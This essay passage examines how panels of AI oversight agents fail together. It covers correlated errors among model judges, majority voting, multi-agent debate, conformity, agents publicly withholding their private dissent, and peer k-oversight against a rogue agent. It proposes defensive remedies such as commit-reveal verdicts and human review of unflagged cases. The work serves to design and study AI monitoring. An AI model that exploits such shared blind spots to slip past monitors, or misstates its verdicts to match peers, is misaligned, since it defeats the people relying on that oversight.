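All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Many of the items were ambiguous to people too, but even on the clearest ones the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would have been worth four to six.

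A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for the majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### From pairs to whole panels

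For two agents, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often both accept the same false claim:

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the agents' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two agents that each miss 10% of harms would jointly miss 1% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. If another 5% of harms lie outside their vocabulary, the total is about 8.5%.

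One way to reduce shared errors is to pair models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models on five datasets, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, mixing families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. In the 10% example, the same fall in correlation would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each agent's miss rate instead would reduce them to 2.0%, so choosing a more accurate second agent may prevent more joint misses than choosing one that differs more from the first.

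Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more agents fail together. Suppose three agents each miss 10 of 100 harms, and each pair shares two of those misses. If every pair shares the same two, all three agents miss those harms. If each pair shares a different two, no harm is missed by all three. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that a panel's vote cannot be right when none of its models proposes the right answer, and measures how often this happens. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). Estimates based on pairwise correlations predicted less than half that. The count is small, and newer models would probably solve some of these problems, but the same limit applies to any panel. An operator should therefore test all the oversight agents on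 the same labelled harms and count the harms that every agent misses.

None of these studies measured the effect of a shared vocabulary. They used questions with known answers, mostly multiple-choice, and found overlapping errors that probably come from similar training and difficult questions. A common vocabulary would add to these shared errors wherever it omits something the agents need to report.

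### Does discussing a case correct shared errors?

The agents could compare reasons before they decide, as the Federation's agents would before a vote. Researchers test this with multi-agent debate, in which each model answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasons, and revises its own answer over one or more rounds. A majority vote then usually decides the group's answer.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five copies of the same model with a simple vote on their first answers, across seven benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 62.0% for a single copy, 69.9% for the best form of debate and 72.4% for the vote. For Qwen2.5 7B, the vote also scored higher than debate, 76.9% to 73.8%, but the whole difference came from one benchmark, a set of arithmetic problems.

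Choi and colleagues also prove that, for simplified agents, debate leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged. If each agent is 60% likely to be right, then on average 60% of the answers an agent reads are right, and averaging them in leaves its expected belief in the right answer at 60%. The proof assumes that agents give right and wrong answers equal weight, so debate can do better if good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones.

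Bad arguments sometimes prevail when models debate. In tests with three small models, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that the effect of debate on a group's accuracy ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 5.6. Both extremes occurred on general-knowledge questions, where a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%, while a group with one of each model gained 5.6 points. On common-sense questions, every group did worse after debating.

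These models are old, but some later results are similar. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) reports that a single agent scored 83.4% on a contract task, while debating groups scored about 80% and generated 2.6 to 5.8 times as much text. *L-MAD* (2026) found that on legal reasoning, adding agents helped slightly but adding rounds of discussion reduced accuracy.

### Conformity among models

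One reason for such losses is conformity. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) ran comparable tests on twelve language models, and the six that could reliably solve the tasks alone conformed 10.4% of the time. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which for oversight agents would be the borderline cases where a second opinion is most useful. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models moved readily to an answer close to their own but hardly at all to a distant one, and that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five.

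A model that switches to the majority's answer may still carry traces of its first one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) detected the original premise in models' internal activations while they were stating the majority's answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid that answer.

Agents sometimes change their answers without any influence from peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 5,200 answers that GPT-4o agents had given alone to questions on which they disagreed. In 37% of these cases, the answer wasn't stable even when the agent reconsidered it by itself. A study that counted every change as conformity would therefore overstate the effect.

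Newer models may have the opposite problem and rarely change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 opinion questions among GPT-5.6 models and others. The final choice was the same as the first in 92–97% of comparisons. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in at least 71% of replies, compared with at most 19% for agents told to be hostile. The questions had no right answers, so the study couldn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that a receiver can't infer much from how strongly agents say they agree.

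Discussion also can't be relied on to remove a bias that all the agents share. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents built on one base model started with different evidence and positions, yet the group's final majority generally matched that model's answer when prompted directly in 65–76% of cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave AI judges either sound or mistaken background beliefs before they watched a debate. The debate raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.9 points among judges with sound beliefs and lowered it by 1.7 to 12.6 points among those with mistaken ones. A wrong definition loaded by every agent could plausibly have a similar effect to those mistaken beliefs.

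### When exchange helps

The argument for exchange is strongest when agents hold different evidence. The privacy evaluator may have the transcript and another agent may have the delivery log, and only the two together show that Ana's diagnosis reached Ben. A vote can't combine these facts, because each agent votes only on the part it has seen.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models on tasks like this, in which only the pooled clues reveal the answer. They asked each agent for its answer twice, once in front of the group and once in private. An agent withholds dissent if it states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one. In their mathematical model, a correct minority can win over the group only if agents withhold dissent less often than a critical rate:

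c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves after seeing dissent, and a is how often an agent that repeats the majority's answer also adopts it privately. With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate of withheld dissent is about 55%, above which a correct minority dies out.

The experiments fitted this pattern. Discussion helped less as withholding rose above each group's critical rate, and telling agents to answer honestly increased the benefit. Turning off the models' built-in reasoning also helped, because reasoning made them more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately. But when Mansuri and colleagues stopped agents from withholding at all, only one of four models improved. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had little disagreement to reveal.

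Differences in agents' confidence can also help, if the confidence is reliable. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) started debates from deliberately varied answers and had agents state calibrated confidence, which the others took into account. This method outperformed ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. Many AI judges are not well calibrated, so oversight agents would need better calibration before using it.

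Discussion helps with a harm outside the shared vocabulary only if at least one agent can raise it. Agents that exchange only listed categories and scores have no way to do so.

### Making several agents responsible for each harm

Another approach is to distribute authority so that several agents could each have stopped any harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines peer k-oversight as an arrangement in which at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. An agent is responsible if, at some point before the harm, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did.

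The main example has three lakes and six factories, which take turns dumping one load of waste each. Every factory borders two lakes, and every lake borders four factories. The fish in a lake die only if all four of its factories dump waste there. One agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can save all the fish by putting one load in each lake, because the other can then add at most two loads to any lake. Both agents are therefore responsible if fish die.

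Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one. The algorithm numbers each decision point by how many avoidable wrong choices separate it from harm. It assigns the points numbered 1 to agent 1, those numbered 2 to agent 2, and so on. Every route to harm passes down through all these numbers, so each agent makes at least one wrong choice along it.

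If a reply needs approval from both the privacy evaluator and the intervention agent, the system has two-oversight, since either could have blocked it. A majority vote among three agents doesn't guarantee even one-oversight, because when all three approve a harmful reply in turn, none of them could have guaranteed a block alone. Kurishita's supermajority for escalation has the same problem, because no single agent can force an escalation when the others all vote against it.

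The theory takes the list of harmful outcomes as given and includes no error probabilities. It covers whether an agent had the power to prevent a harm, not whether the agent would recognise it. If two agents each have a veto and a 10% miss rate, they let through 1% of harms when their errors are independent and 3.7% when the correlation is 0.3. If their shared vocabulary has no term for a harm, they let every instance through, even though both count as responsible. Two copies of the same model would also satisfy the definition, because it requires two agents, not two different models. Mohsen and Naumov present two-oversight as a defence against a single rogue agent, but this defence works only if the other agent can tell that something is wrong.

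### Which remedies reach the missing harms?

Having each agent record its verdict before it reads the others' takes little extra work and prevents conformity at that stage. To enforce the order, each agent can first send a hash of its verdict combined with a secret random value, then reveal both once all the hashes have arrived. An agent that changed its verdict to match the others would fail the hash check. The agents can still discuss the case afterwards, when they can all see the first verdicts and the audit agent has a record of them. This preserves any initial disagreement, but agents with the same gap will still record the same wrong verdict.

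An "other" category with a required free-text description would let agents report harms that the vocabulary doesn't cover. Suppose each of the three agents uses it to report half of these harms. If each agent notices harms independently of the others, the joint miss rate falls from 5.1% to 0.7%. If they all notice the same half, it falls only to 2.6%. The second figure may be closer to the truth because models' errors overlap so much. Agents should use the category only when no other fits, since senders of threat intelligence often used free text even where STIX offered a precise field. The receiver should also treat the description as untrusted, like any other free text in a finding.

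Using several vocabularies makes it less likely that a harm falls outside all of them. If two vocabularies each omit 5% of harms but only 2% are missing from both, agents that use different vocabularies will both lack a category for only that 2%. The benefit is smaller if one vocabulary was partly copied from the other. Translating between vocabularies can also remove the benefit. If the privacy evaluator reports manipulation and the intervention agent's vocabulary has no equivalent term, software that drops the unmatched term keeps the intervention agent from learning about the manipulation. The software should pass on the original label and definition and send the case to a person.

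People also need to review cases that no agent flagged, but random sampling is slow. If 1% of conversations contain a harm and 5% of harms have no category, one conversation in 2,000 contains an uncategorised harm. Reviewers would have to read about 6,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. They would do better to start with "other" reports, cases on which the first verdicts differed, and customers' complaints. Complaints are especially useful because customers don't use the agents' vocabulary.

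Software can give reviewers some help in choosing cases. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that two models both accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31–48% of the claims in the tenth it ranked highest were false, compared with 5–18% in a random selection. On unfamiliar datasets, its ranking was much closer to chance. Uncategorised harms are unfamiliar almost by definition, so the detector would probably be least reliable for them, and they are the cases where reviewers most need its help.

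The same team tested a check that needs no labelled cases. It gives a model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error. The check catches contradictions but misses mistakes that are consistent with each other, which is the kind agents would make if they all lacked a concept.

When reviewers find a recurring harm that the vocabulary lacks, somebody has to add it. A company can do this for its own agents, but when several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance, none of them can change the whole system alone. Until the shared vocabulary is updated, a company that uses an ontology can define "manipulation to prevent cancellation" as a type of some broader harm already in the vocabulary. If it publishes that definition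 with its findings, other agents can apply their existing rules for the broader harm.
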